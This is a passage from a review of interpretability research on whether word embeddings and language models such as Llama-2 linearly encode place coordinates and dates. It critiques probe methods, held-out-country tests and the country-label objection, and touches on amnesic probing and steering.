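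The experiment may also have understated what the models contained. Liétard and colleagues did not search for the best layer, and they did not tune the penalty for accuracy. They used small models and thousands of cities, though Barenholtz reports that Gurnee and Tegmark criticised the study for using small models and only a few hundred cities. Barenholtz's 2026 rerun used averaged static word vectors on Gurnee and Tegmark's much larger 2023 dataset. It reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for place coordinates, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2.

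### Which co-occurrences a map needs

A regression shows that coordinates are recoverable from word vectors, but not which features of the text make them recoverable. Louwerse and Zwaan had assumed that writers mention neighbouring cities together. In experiments first presented in 2020, Avery and colleagues tested how much the recovery of coordinates depends on such mentions. They wrote their own text because ordinary text mixes many kinds of clue.

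Avery and colleagues invented three maps, each with 20 cities named A to T. The cities were scattered at random on one map, grouped in clusters on another and arranged in a circle on the third. For each map, they wrote a sentence about every ordered pair of cities, which makes 380 sentences. One set of sentences used compass directions, as in "A is north of B", and another used only "near" and "far".

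They then built texts of 10,000 sentences in two ways. Under uniform sampling, every sentence appeared equally often. Under distance-based sampling, sentences about nearby cities appeared more often. (The formula printed in the paper would favour distant pairs instead, but the rest of the paper contradicts it.)

In Study 1, Avery and colleagues applied LSA, GloVe, a version of word2vec and a table of PMI values with negatives set to zero. They used multidimensional scaling to turn the resulting similarities into maps, which they compared with the originals. With uniform sampling, only 2 of the 24 maps matched the original significantly, both with a correlation of 0.77. The others had correlations between 0.06 and 0.47. With distance-based sampling, 23 of the 24 matched, with correlations between 0.67 and 1.

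The uniform texts state how every pair of cities is related, so a person could draw a rough map from them. The four methods cannot use most of this information, because every city appears with every other city equally often and the methods largely ignore word order. They treat "A is north of B" much like "B is north of A".

Avery and colleagues concluded that standard methods need nearby cities to co-occur more often than distant ones. This is well supported for their texts, which contain only city names and spatial relations. In ordinary text, cities can also have similar vectors because they appear with the same language, river or state, as Memphis and Nashville do with "Tennessee" in the earlier LSA example. The experiment did not include such words, so it cannot show that nearby cities must co-occur directly in ordinary text.

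Study 2 used a model that stores every sentence separately instead of compressing them into one vector per word. To compare cities a and b, it goes through every other word i in the text:

sim(a, b) = Σᵢ cosine(context(a, i), context(b, i))

Here context(a, i) is what remains of the sentences containing both a and i after removing those two words. Suppose that A and B are near each other and far from C. The sentences linking A to C and B to C both leave "far", so A and B come out as similar. Comparing A with C through B gives "near" in one case and "far" in the other.

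The model reproduced all three maps from both sets of sentences and under both kinds of sampling, with correlations of 0.83 to 1, so it did not need nearby cities to co-occur more often. But its success depends on the rule for comparing cities, which Avery and colleagues had designed for this purpose. For places, the rule amounts to triangulation, since two cities with the same relations to all the others are probably close together.

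### Axes from the words for north and south

Neither study by Avery and colleagues could tell which way was north, since both used scaling. Gatti and colleagues found a way to fix the directions without fitting anything to true coordinates. Their experiments with students, described above, used a "linguistic latitude" that they had first tried on 25 European capitals, with fastText vectors in eight languages:

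linguistic latitude = cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

They computed linguistic longitude the same way from "East" and "West". True latitude accounted for 24% of the variation in linguistic latitude, and true longitude for 10% of the variation in linguistic longitude. Both relationships were statistically significant, but the map was heavily distorted. The values are differences between cosines, so they indicate direction but not degrees.

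Gatti and colleagues presented this as a challenge to the view that mental maps depend on specialised spatial systems in the brain, such as the cells that respond to an animal's position. They argued that map-like structure can arise without any spatial computation. The vectors come from a network that adjusts its weights whenever it mispredicts which words occur together. They called this learning rule mathematically equivalent to the Rescorla–Wagner model, which describes how animals learn associations, and nothing in the rule is specific to space.

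The argument is convincing about the learning process. However, the researchers added the spatial step afterwards, by choosing four direction words and arranging the differences on two perpendicular axes. The experiment shows that a rough map can be derived from associations, but not that the vectors function as a map.

### Years and dates

Time received much less attention than place. Gupta and colleagues' study included a few dates for countries, with mixed results. For the year a country adopted its national anthem, available for 97 countries, the typical ranking error was 27%, compared with 43% for guessing the mean. For the founding date, available for 61 countries, the error was 46%, worse than the 41% for guessing the mean. Gupta and colleagues attributed the poor result to the small number of examples.

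Louwerse, Raisig and colleagues (2015), in *Time after Time in Words*, looked for chronological order by counting how often each pair of years from 1901 to 2000 occurred within five words of each other in a trillion words of text. They then used the older method of multidimensional scaling to arrange the years along a line. The correlation with the true order was 0.99. It was 0.90 with LSA similarities from a smaller collection, which lacked three of the years.

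Such a result might reflect numerical order instead of history, since 1953 is also the number between 1952 and 1954. Louwerse and colleagues replied that a two-dimensional layout grouped the years into 1901–1945, 1946–1985 and 1986–2000, which look like historical periods. Names are a harder test because they contain no numbers. For eight Soviet leaders, the correlation with the order in which they held power was 0.74 from direct counts and 0.75 from LSA. For 37 surnames of American presidents, it was 0.37 from direct counts and 0.78 from LSA.

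These methods recover a sequence but not dates. None of these studies used static vectors to estimate a person's year of birth or death. Barenholtz did so in 2026, using the historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's study.

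## Linear probes find places and dates in Llama-2, 2023

In 2021, Liétard and colleagues probed early transformers for the locations of cities, and even the best model's estimates were off by about 3,000 kilometres. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same kind of linear probe on much larger models. The largest had 70 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers), compared with about 345 million in the 2021 study. They presented their results at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, and several later researchers have reused their data.

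### Six sets of names

| Dataset | Names | The probe estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | Caspian Sea |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | Fenway Park |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | Cleopatra |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | Stephen King's *It* |
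| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | a headline about the pilgrimage to Mecca |

The world places came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and include cities, lakes, islands and buildings. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any place whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020, because a model's training data may contain too little text about it. The New York list came from the city government and covers schools, churches, bridges and public housing. For the historical figures, they kept up to 350 of the most famous people who died in each decade. The headlines appeared in the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020.

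About a quarter of the names in the world dataset originally ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe on the last token would then have used the state's name, so Gurnee and Tegmark changed such names to the form "Iowa's Dallas County". They also put the creator's name before each title, since many songs and books have generic titles.

All works by one creator went into either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a probe could have dated one Queen song from the others. New York buildings in one complex, such as a university, were also kept together.

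Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge two biases in the world list. It draws only on English Wikipedia, which favours English-speaking countries, and it contains far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country.

### Accuracy by layer and model size

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names through three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion. They fitted a separate ridge probe at every layer. The table gives R² on the test names for Llama-2, using the layer 60% of the way through each model.

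| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

In all six datasets, R² rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark expect this information to come from much the same parts of the network that recall other facts. Earlier research had traced factual recall to multilayer perceptrons in the early and middle layers, acting mostly on the last token of a name.

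Probes consistently scored higher on larger models. They also scored much higher on the Llama-2 models than on the Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this gap to the amount of training text, about 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia. The two families differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

R² penalises a 500-kilometre error equally everywhere, although such an error matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also computed a proximity error. For Rome, this is the share of all places whose estimated positions are closer to Rome's true position than Rome's own estimated position is. A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing gives 0.5.

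The proximity error for world places, averaged over countries, was 0.071 in both the 7B and the 70B model, even though the 70B model had a higher R². One possible reason is that this average gives a country with few names as much weight as the United States. For New York, the error averaged over boroughs fell from 0.331 in the 7B model to 0.262 in the 70B model.

Gurnee and Tegmark had expected poor results for New York because most of the places are obscure. Since the largest model did relatively best there, they suggested that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities.

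### How much the spelling of a name reveals

A place's location can sometimes be predicted from the text of its name, without any knowledge of geography. "Iowa's Dallas County" contains the name of a state, and some New York names contain a borough or a street number. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well such clues predict coordinates and dates. Garg broke each name into fragments of two to four characters, so that "Rome" becomes "Ro", "om", "me", "Rom", "ome" and "Rome". Garg then trained simple regression models on the fragment counts, using the same training and test names as the original probes but no language model.

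Garg then calculated how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score the Llama-2 probes had closed:

(R² of probe − R² of spelling) / (1 − R² of spelling)

| Dataset | R², spelling alone | Gap closed, 7B | Gap closed, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
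| News headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

The world result holds up well. Spelling accounts for about two-thirds of the raw score, but the activations contain a great deal that the regression could not learn from spelling. The evidence for New York largely disappears once spelling is taken into account. Garg reran the 7B probe and got an R² of 0.218, almost identical to the published 0.219 and lower than the score from spelling alone. The 70B score of 0.359 is within the margin of error of the spelling score, so the larger model may have improved only by making better use of clues in the names.

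The percentages are approximate. No one knows the highest R² that a perfect reader of these names could reach, so Garg assumed 1, which understates the share closed. A better method could learn more from the same fragments, so the spelling scores may be too low, which would overstate the share. The comparison allowed nonlinear methods for spelling, while the original probes were linear. A low percentage means that the probe's score is not evidence of anything beyond spelling, but it doesn't show that the model relies on spelling.

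### Is the information linear?

A linear probe can miss information that is present in another form. Suppose a model represented longitude λ by the two numbers cos λ and sin λ. These numbers change smoothly across the 180th meridian, where longitude jumps from 180° to −180°. For places spread evenly around the globe, the best linear probe on these two numbers would predict longitude with an R² of only 6/π², or about 0.61. A nonlinear probe could recover longitude almost exactly.

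Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by replacing the linear probe with a small neural network:

W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the activation, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The network computes 256 intermediate numbers. Across the three Llama-2 models and six datasets, it beat the linear probe in nine of the 18 comparisons, never by more than 0.02. It trailed the linear probe most on headlines in the 7B model, scoring 0.467 against 0.564.

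They took this as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, or are at least linearly decodable. The weaker wording is safer, because a linear probe also recovered latitude from the invented country labels for Norway, Italy and Kenya, which contained no map. The network's failure to improve on the linear probe is also limited evidence, since a network with over a million weights can easily overfit a training set of tens of thousands of names.

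The world places were a partial exception. The network's R² on them was 0.015 to 0.020 higher than the linear probe's in all three models. This gain removed 13 to 19% of the remaining squared error. The jump in longitude at the 180th meridian is one possible reason.

Konkol and colleagues had avoided the jump by estimating points on a sphere instead. In the LessWrong post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) fitted linear probes to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to estimate the three coordinates of such a point. The data were the world places, minus about 7,000 for which the model had named the wrong country. For places not used in the fitting, the estimates were on average 535 miles (about 860 kilometres) from the true positions, measured in a straight line through the Earth. Excluding places the model did not know probably lowered this average.

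The post concludes that language models contain fairly good linear representations of both a globe and an atlas. But a probe with thousands of weights may find both in the same activations, so its success with one set of coordinates doesn't show which of them, if either, the model uses. A commenter suspected that very simple models would give similar results because nearby place names are statistically associated, and linked to Louwerse and Zwaan's 2009 paper.

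Latitude, longitude and year are in any case not the only quantities that a linear probe can recover. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, developed a method that chooses the target of the probe as well as its weights. For a place or date z with activation x, it looks for the function f that makes this sum as small as possible over the training examples:

Σ (f(z) − w · x − b)² + penalties on large weights and on wiggly functions

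The function f must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which rules out a trivial constant solution. The method first finds the best-predicted function, then the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. An ordinary probe fixes f in advance, for example as the latitude.

Modell applied the method to Llama-2-7B with 29,503 of Gurnee and Tegmark's songs, films and books and 17,381 of their US places, using half of each for testing. For release dates, the best-predicted function was very close to the year itself. For US places, the best-predicted function scored higher than either latitude or longitude, and three functions scored well above the rest. Modell rotated the 32 best place functions using a standard statistical technique that makes each function large for only a few places and close to zero elsewhere. Many of the rotated functions picked out individual states. A similar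 rotation of the five best time functions separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

This agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that location and date are linearly decodable, and the scores again rose over the first half of the layers. But it weakens the idea that latitude and longitude are the natural coordinates of the model's activations. A probe can decode whether a place is in Texas as well as its latitude, and the latitude estimates could come partly from information about the state.

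### Changing the text before a name

The text before a name can change its activation, so Gurnee and Tegmark tried several prompts. In one, they asked for the latitude and longitude of the place, or for the release date of the work. In others, for the US and New York datasets, they mentioned the country or city to clarify ambiguous names such as "City Hall". Neither kind of prompt made much difference to R².

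This was reasonable to expect, because a model trained to predict the next token has to prepare for whatever follows a name. A text may mention the Caspian Sea without including a question about its location. The result suggests that the model computes information about location from the name alone.

Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² by an amount that surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. Writing the name in capitals lowered it less. They think capitals interfere with how the early layers assemble fragments into a familiar word. For headlines, adding a full stop and probing its activation instead of the last word's notably improved the results, which suggests that the model gathers information about a sentence at its closing punctuation.

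Gurnee and Tegmark describe the representations as fairly robust to prompting, which is true of sensible prompts. But the effect of the random tokens shows that the decodable information depends on context, and names in ordinary text follow much more varied material than these prompts.

### Probing a few principal components

To limit what a probe could memorise about individual names, Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only the largest principal components of the activations, cutting the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

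As Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on more principal components of the model's activations, the rank correlation with the true coordinates and dates rose much faster than R² did. They regard this as further evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly. They argue that the order of places is prominent enough to appear in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs the additional components to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years. They say a probe needs more than a few components because the first few mainly separate kinds of entity, such as cities from natural features.

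A simpler explanation is that components separating Europe from Africa and Asia would already put many places in roughly the right order from north to south, without encoding finer positions. The components also came from activations for lists of places or dated entities, so differences between places or periods were likely to be among the largest sources of variation. In ordinary text, activations vary for many other reasons, and geography might be much less prominent.

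Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries and periods out of the probes' training data to test whether a probe had learned the arrangement of countries from the coordinates supplied to it. Neither the prompts nor the principal components could show this. They also altered individual neurons to look for evidence that the model uses the information about place and time.

### Smaller models and uneven errors

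Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, extended the world experiment to a wider range of models, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Llama-2, BERT and RoBERTa. They placed each name in the question "Where is X in the world?" and probed the last token of the name.

R² rose with model size in every family, and even the tiny models gave recognisable world maps. BERT-large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times its size, consistent with how well BERT did against GPT-2 in the 2021 study. Two multilingual model families did slightly worse than comparable models, although their training text was probably more geographically diverse.

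Larger models usually have longer activations, which give a probe more weights to fit. To check whether this explained the trend, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, doubling its length without adding information. The scores fell slightly, and the researchers concluded that length alone was not the cause. The check is weak because a ridge probe on a duplicated activation is mathematically the same as a probe on the original with half the penalty. The copy adds no new directions for the probe to combine, unlike the extra length in a larger model's activations.

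In the Pythia models, Godey and colleagues found larger errors in Oceania, South Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Errors fell on every continent as the models grew, but the gap between continents did not close significantly. They measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes and which is 0 if every country has the same error. The coefficient rose with model size, and they concluded that larger models are more geographically biased.

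That conclusion depends on measuring inequality in relative terms. Suppose a small model has mean squared errors of 4 for one country and 2 for another, and a large model has errors of 2 and 0.5. The large model is better for both countries, and the difference between the two countries' errors narrows from 2 to 1.5. But the Gini coefficient, in its usual form, rises from 0.17 to 0.30 because the ratio of the errors doubles.

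Godey and colleagues compared the errors with how often each country's name occurs in a sample of The Pile, Pythia's training text. They counted the names of countries rather than places because a search for the Swiss town of Fully, for example, would mostly find the English adverb. Places in frequently mentioned countries tended to have smaller errors, though the correlation was mild and not significant for the smallest model. A place's population was not correlated with its error.

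### Commercial models without a fitted probe

Companies such as OpenAI and Google do not let outsiders see the activations of their commercial models, but they do sell embedding models, which return a single vector for a whole text. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested these vectors without fitting any weights. They chose pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, such as a place in the far north and one in the far south. They then subtracted one vector of each pair from the other, added up the differences and compared every other text with the result:

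d = Σ (p − q), score(c) = cos(c, d)

Here p and q are the vectors of a pair, and c is the vector of the text to be ranked. Gatti and colleagues used a similar axis in 2022, with the words for north and south instead of known places. The researcher still has to know some places or dates at the extremes, but only a few.

Feuerstein and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For a set of famous places, Google's text-embedding-004 with two seed pairs gave a τ of 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude, which means about 81% and 90% of pairs were in the right order. After rescaling, Stonehenge and Machu Picchu fell near their true positions on a map, but the Statue of Liberty was far off. Copies of the statue around the world, or the ordinary meanings of the words in its name, may explain the error.

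Feuerstein and colleagues also looked at whether the vectors represent longitude as a loop. They split cities into three stretches, from Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo back to Manhattan across the Pacific. The values of τ were 0.788, 0.451 and 0.848. They thought the last value might point to a circular representation. But a good ordering within a stretch requires only that its cities become gradually less like one end and more like the other. They were still working on a direct test with a circular projection.

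Feuerstein and colleagues also ranked State of the Union addresses, the annual speeches of US presidents to Congress, by date from 1988 to 2019. With three seed pairs, τ was 0.79 for a Voyage AI model and 0.59 for OpenAI's ada-002. Speeches refer to current events and contain much more information about their dates than names do. Some signal remained after the researchers masked years, events and people's names, but they call those results preliminary.

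A larger test used newspaper articles from May 2020 to October 2025, averaged by day. Axes built from early and late days ordered the days between them well, while control axes built from randomly assigned days did much worse. The method failed for dates outside the range of the days used to build the axes. Feuerstein and colleagues concluded that the axis reflects how the news changed during a particular period and is not a universal representation of time.

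### Newer open models

In 2026, Modell and Garg were still analysing Llama-2, which is old but has the advantage of being trained only on text. Some newer models also accept images, so a map found in their activations could come partly from pictures.

Among experiments on models from 2025 and 2026, the closest to Gurnee and Tegmark's had a different aim. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B describe places in Los Angeles and London from their coordinates, then compared the descriptions with text from Airbnb listings. Of the three models, only gpt-oss-20b is text-only.

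Before further training, two of the models scored worse than a description picked at random from the listings, and Gemma did only slightly better. Chu and colleagues inferred that the models knew little about the geography of these cities, which fits the weak New York results for Llama-2. However, the random description had an advantage because it was written in the style of an Airbnb listing.

Chu and colleagues then trained the models further on the listings, giving locations either as written coordinates or as vectors designed to reflect distance and direction. Written coordinates worked best for places seen in this training, while the vectors worked better for districts left out of it. Probes of individual layers suggested that the models given vectors were organised more spatially. Those models had coordinates as input, so the probes measured what the models had learned from coordinates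 as well as from text.

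## Does the model hold coordinates or only country labels? The 2023 tests

A probe can locate places accurately even if the model contains no map. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection to their own results. They expected Llama-2 to have a nearly independent yes-or-no feature for each country, such as a direction in the activations for "this place is in Italy". A probe could use each country's latitude as the weight for its feature, which would put every place at the centre of its country even if the model did not represent how the countries are arranged.

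Barenholtz later calculated that such a probe, by placing each test name at the average coordinates of its true country, would get an R² of about 0.96, higher than any Llama-2 probe reached.

### A country missing from the training data

Take the invented model whose activation for a place is just a country label, with one number each for Norway, Italy and Kenya. A probe for latitude computes

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

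where b is a constant and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three numbers. Suppose that a researcher fits it on 100 Norwegian cities at latitude 62 and 100 Italian cities at latitude 42, but leaves out Kenya. Since x₃ is 0 for every city in the training data, w₃ has no effect on the errors. It affects only ridge regression's penalty on large weights, which is smallest when w₃ is 0. With λ = 1, the other values are b = 52, w₁ = 9.9 and w₂ = −9.9, so Norwegian cities come out at 61.9 and Italian ones at 42.1. Every Kenyan city comes out at 52, the average of the training data and about the latitude of Warsaw.

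Now suppose the activation contains a single number equal to a tenth of the latitude, which is 6.2 in Norway, 4.2 in Italy and 0 in Kenya. A probe fitted on the same 200 cities learns a weight close to 10 and a constant close to 0, so it correctly places Kenya near the equator even though none of those cities are Kenyan.

Leaving a country out of the training data can therefore distinguish the two possibilities. If the model has only country labels, the missing country's cities should all land near the average of the training data, but if it has coordinates that vary smoothly across borders, the cities should land near their true positions.

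### Why random labels do not answer the objection

Researchers already had a standard way to check whether a probe was learning the task itself rather than reading information from the model, which was to refit the probe on random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. They called the gap between the probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones its selectivity.

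A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an early language model, predicted real part-of-speech labels with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, which suggests that the first layer made individual words easier to memorise.

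The shuffled coordinates that Liétard and colleagues used were a version of this check for geography. To compare the two errors, they computed

error reduction = 1 − (probe's error / error with shuffled coordinates)

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than the control. For the linear probe on the large BERT model, it is 0.55.

A model with only country labels would also pass this check. A probe trained on its activations would place new Italian cities in Italy but find no pattern in shuffled coordinates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". For places, it may only show that the activations encode something that varies with location, such as the country. To address the country-label objection, a control would have to move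 whole countries to random positions while keeping each country's cities together. If a probe did as well on that scrambled world as on the real one, its success would not be evidence of a map.

### Results for missing countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark instead left out one block of data at a time. For the world places, they fitted each probe without one country and tested it on that country. They did the same with American states, New York boroughs, the centuries in which historical figures died, the decades in which songs, films and books came out, and the years of the headlines.

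Each probe's score is its proximity error, the share of estimates that land closer to a place's true position, or an event's true date, than the estimate for that place or event. The table gives the results for the 70B model, averaged over the blocks. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the probe's advantage over random guessing (a score of 0.5) disappeared when the block was missing.

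| Block left out | Error with block in training data | Error with block left out | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 22% |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 18% |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 72% |
| Century of death | 0.115 | 0.119 | 1% |
| Decade of release | 0.105 | 0.122 | 4% |
| Year of headline | 0.182 | 0.200 | 6% |

The error more than doubled for countries but hardly changed for centuries. For New York boroughs, it was close to that of random guessing. Garg considers this consistent with the finding that the spelling of names could explain the New York scores.

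Larger models were not clearly better at placing a missing region. From the 7B to the 70B model, the error for American states fell from 0.144 to 0.121 when the state was in the training data, but only from 0.192 to 0.188 when it was missing. For missing countries, the three models' errors were 0.170, 0.156 and 0.164.

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the probes clearly beat random guessing on missing blocks. But random guessing is a lenient comparison, because a model with only country labels would put a missing country at the average location. If cities are spread evenly, always guessing the middle gives a mean proximity error of 0.375 on a line and about 0.29 on a circular map. Real cities are not evenly spread, so the figure for the world could be higher or lower. The 0.164 for countries is therefore less impressive than it looks beside the 0.5 for random guessing, though the 0.119 for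 centuries is still far below what guessing the average would probably give.

The direction of the errors is more informative. Gurnee and Tegmark compared the centre of each missing country's estimates with the country's true centre and with the average of the training data. The estimates generally lay in the right direction from the average, but at the wrong position. If the model held only separate country labels, the estimates would stay at the average.

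### Why broader labels would also pass

Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the probe reads features the model has learned and memorises only the conversion from the model's own coordinates to degrees. They acknowledged that it didn't fully rule out a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that does not follow national borders. Labels for a continent, a climate or a language would carry over to a country missing from the probe's training data.

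We can illustrate this with the invented model by adding two numbers to each activation, one for Europe and one for Africa. We fit the probe on cities in Norway, Italy and Kenya, with Kenya at latitude 0 and a penalty so small that every estimate is exact. We then test it on Tanzania, whose centre is about 6 degrees south. With country labels alone, the probe would place Tanzanian cities at the average latitude of the training data, about 35 degrees north.

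With the continent labels, the constant is about 30, so the probe must lower its estimate for Kenya by 30 degrees. It can do this through the Kenya label, the Africa label or both. The penalty splits the change equally between them, because two weights of −15 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of −30. Tanzania shares only the Africa label, so the probe places its cities at 30 − 15 = 15 degrees north. This is south of the average, which is the right direction, but 21 degrees too far north. A model that contains no coordinates therefore produces the pattern Gurnee and Tegmark observed, in which the direction is right and the position is wrong.

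The order of cities inside the missing country would be a sharper test. In the invented model, all Tanzanian cities have the same activation and therefore the same estimate, whereas a model with smooth coordinates should place northern Tanzanian cities north of southern ones. The angle between two centres does not measure this order, and proximity error mixes it with the position of the country as a whole.

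### Filling a gap and going beyond the data

The good result for missing centuries has a similar limitation. A probe fitted without people from the fourteenth century is still fitted on people from the thirteenth and fifteenth. Because the probe is linear, its estimate for the average of two activations is the average of its two estimates. Suppose it correctly dates one person's death to 1250 and another's to 1450. If the activation for someone who died in 1350 is halfway between theirs, perhaps because writers describe that person partly in the vocabulary of each period, the estimate must be 1350.

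The result is evidence against the model having only a separate label for each century, since the missing century would then fall at the average of the others. But similar activations for people from neighbouring periods would be enough to produce the result, and gradual change in the vocabulary of historical writing could cause that similarity.

The same reasoning applies to a country surrounded by others, such as Austria. New Zealand is harder to locate because it lies near the edge of the map, and a mixture of activations for places in the training data can only produce an estimate between the estimates for those places. A probe can go beyond its training data only if the activations keep changing in the same way outside the region the data covers. Leaving out one country at a time seldom tests this, since most countries still have neighbours in the training data. In Barenholtz's 2026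 tests, which left out whole continents, neither the language models nor the static vectors located the missing places well.

### Cities and lakes, songs and films

Gurnee and Tegmark had a related concern that a model might encode the latitude of cities along one direction in its activations and the latitude of natural landmarks along a perpendicular one. A single probe could combine the two directions even if the model had no common representation of latitude. If so, a probe fitted without landmarks would have no weight on their direction and should place them near the average latitude.

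They therefore left out one kind of entity at a time. For the 70B model, the proximity errors were:

| Dataset | Error with kind in training data | Error with kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| News headlines | 0.144 | 0.219 |

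Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the probes largely carry over from one kind of entity to another, with songs, films and books as the main exception. Even there, the rank correlation remained high, so the probe still put the works in roughly the right order. The kinds of work are not evenly distributed over time, so a probe fitted on songs and books may date every film too early or too late by a similar amount.

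Gurnee and Tegmark never held out a type of entity that made up most of a dataset, such as populated places in the world data or songs in the entertainment data. The world result shows that a probe fitted mainly on cities and towns works for lakes and buildings, but they did not test the reverse. The result also can't distinguish coordinates from country labels, since Florence and Lake Como would share the label for Italy.

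### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that the model's own coordinate system is a "discretized hierarchical mesh". Under this conjecture, the model has reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and cities, and represents a place as a weighted sum of the nearest ones at each scale.

For example, if Paris and Lyon were reference points, a town halfway between them could have an activation equal to the average of the Paris and Lyon vectors. A probe that puts Paris at 48.9 degrees north and Lyon at 45.8 would put the town at about 47.3. A country label would be the same for every French town. Gurnee and Tegmark proposed that the model represents absolute position by combining reference points in this way, and that larger models have more reference points, at finer scales such as city neighbourhoods.

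The mesh would explain the results for missing countries. A probe trained without French examples cannot learn the weights for reference points used only in France, but it can learn those for Western Europe from Spanish and German places. It should then put France in roughly the right part of the world but not in the right place. Labels for regions would produce the same result, so the 2023 tests can't distinguish a mesh from a hierarchy of labels.

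Later work has not settled the matter either. Modell's finding that many of the best-predicted functions of American places pick out individual states would fit reference points or labels, while Karkada and colleagues describe geographic maps in models as smooth, curved sheets. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested two ways to investigate:

- Extract the model's own features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few recurring patterns, without supplying any coordinates.
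- Examine copies of a model saved during training, to find out whether separate place labels become organised into a map at some point or only gradually.

### Whether the model uses the information

Even if a probe located every missing country correctly, that would not show that the model uses location to predict words. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged this and cited Ravichander and colleagues, whose probes recovered verb tense from networks that did not need it for their task. In one set of artificial tasks, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise unrelated to the task.

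*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a more direct test, which removes a property from a model's activations and measures how its predictions change. In the simplest case, a researcher fits a probe with weights w and subtracts from each activation x the part that lies along w:

x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

Removing the direction a probe reads makes the probe give the same estimate for every input. Another probe can usually still find some of the information in other directions, so the procedure continues until none can. If the model's predictions hardly change, it probably did not rely on the property. The experiments tested linguistic properties and showed that a high probe score did not mean that the model used the property for its main task.

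Removing directions can also damage a model for unrelated reasons. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original removal method with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, removing random directions affected the model's main task more than the original method did, so the original method's effect could not be attributed to the missing property. This did not happen with the newer methods. A similar test for latitude would need to show that removing it changes the model's predictions more than removing random directions does.

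## What happened when researchers altered the representations, 2023 to 2026

Deleting a direction from a model's activations, as amnesic probing does, can show whether the model's predictions get worse without it. Pushing the activations along a direction is a more specific test, because the output should change predictably. If later layers do not use the direction, the probe's estimate will change but the model's output will not.

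### What to compare an edit with

A large enough change to the activations can alter the output whatever its direction, so researchers usually compare an edit with random ones. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which concerns the language a model writes in rather than geography, researchers added a multiple of a "language direction" to the activations, then did the same with random directions scaled to the same length. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 (1/√2048) with any given direction, so a random edit moves the activations about 2% as far along the language direction as the language edit does.

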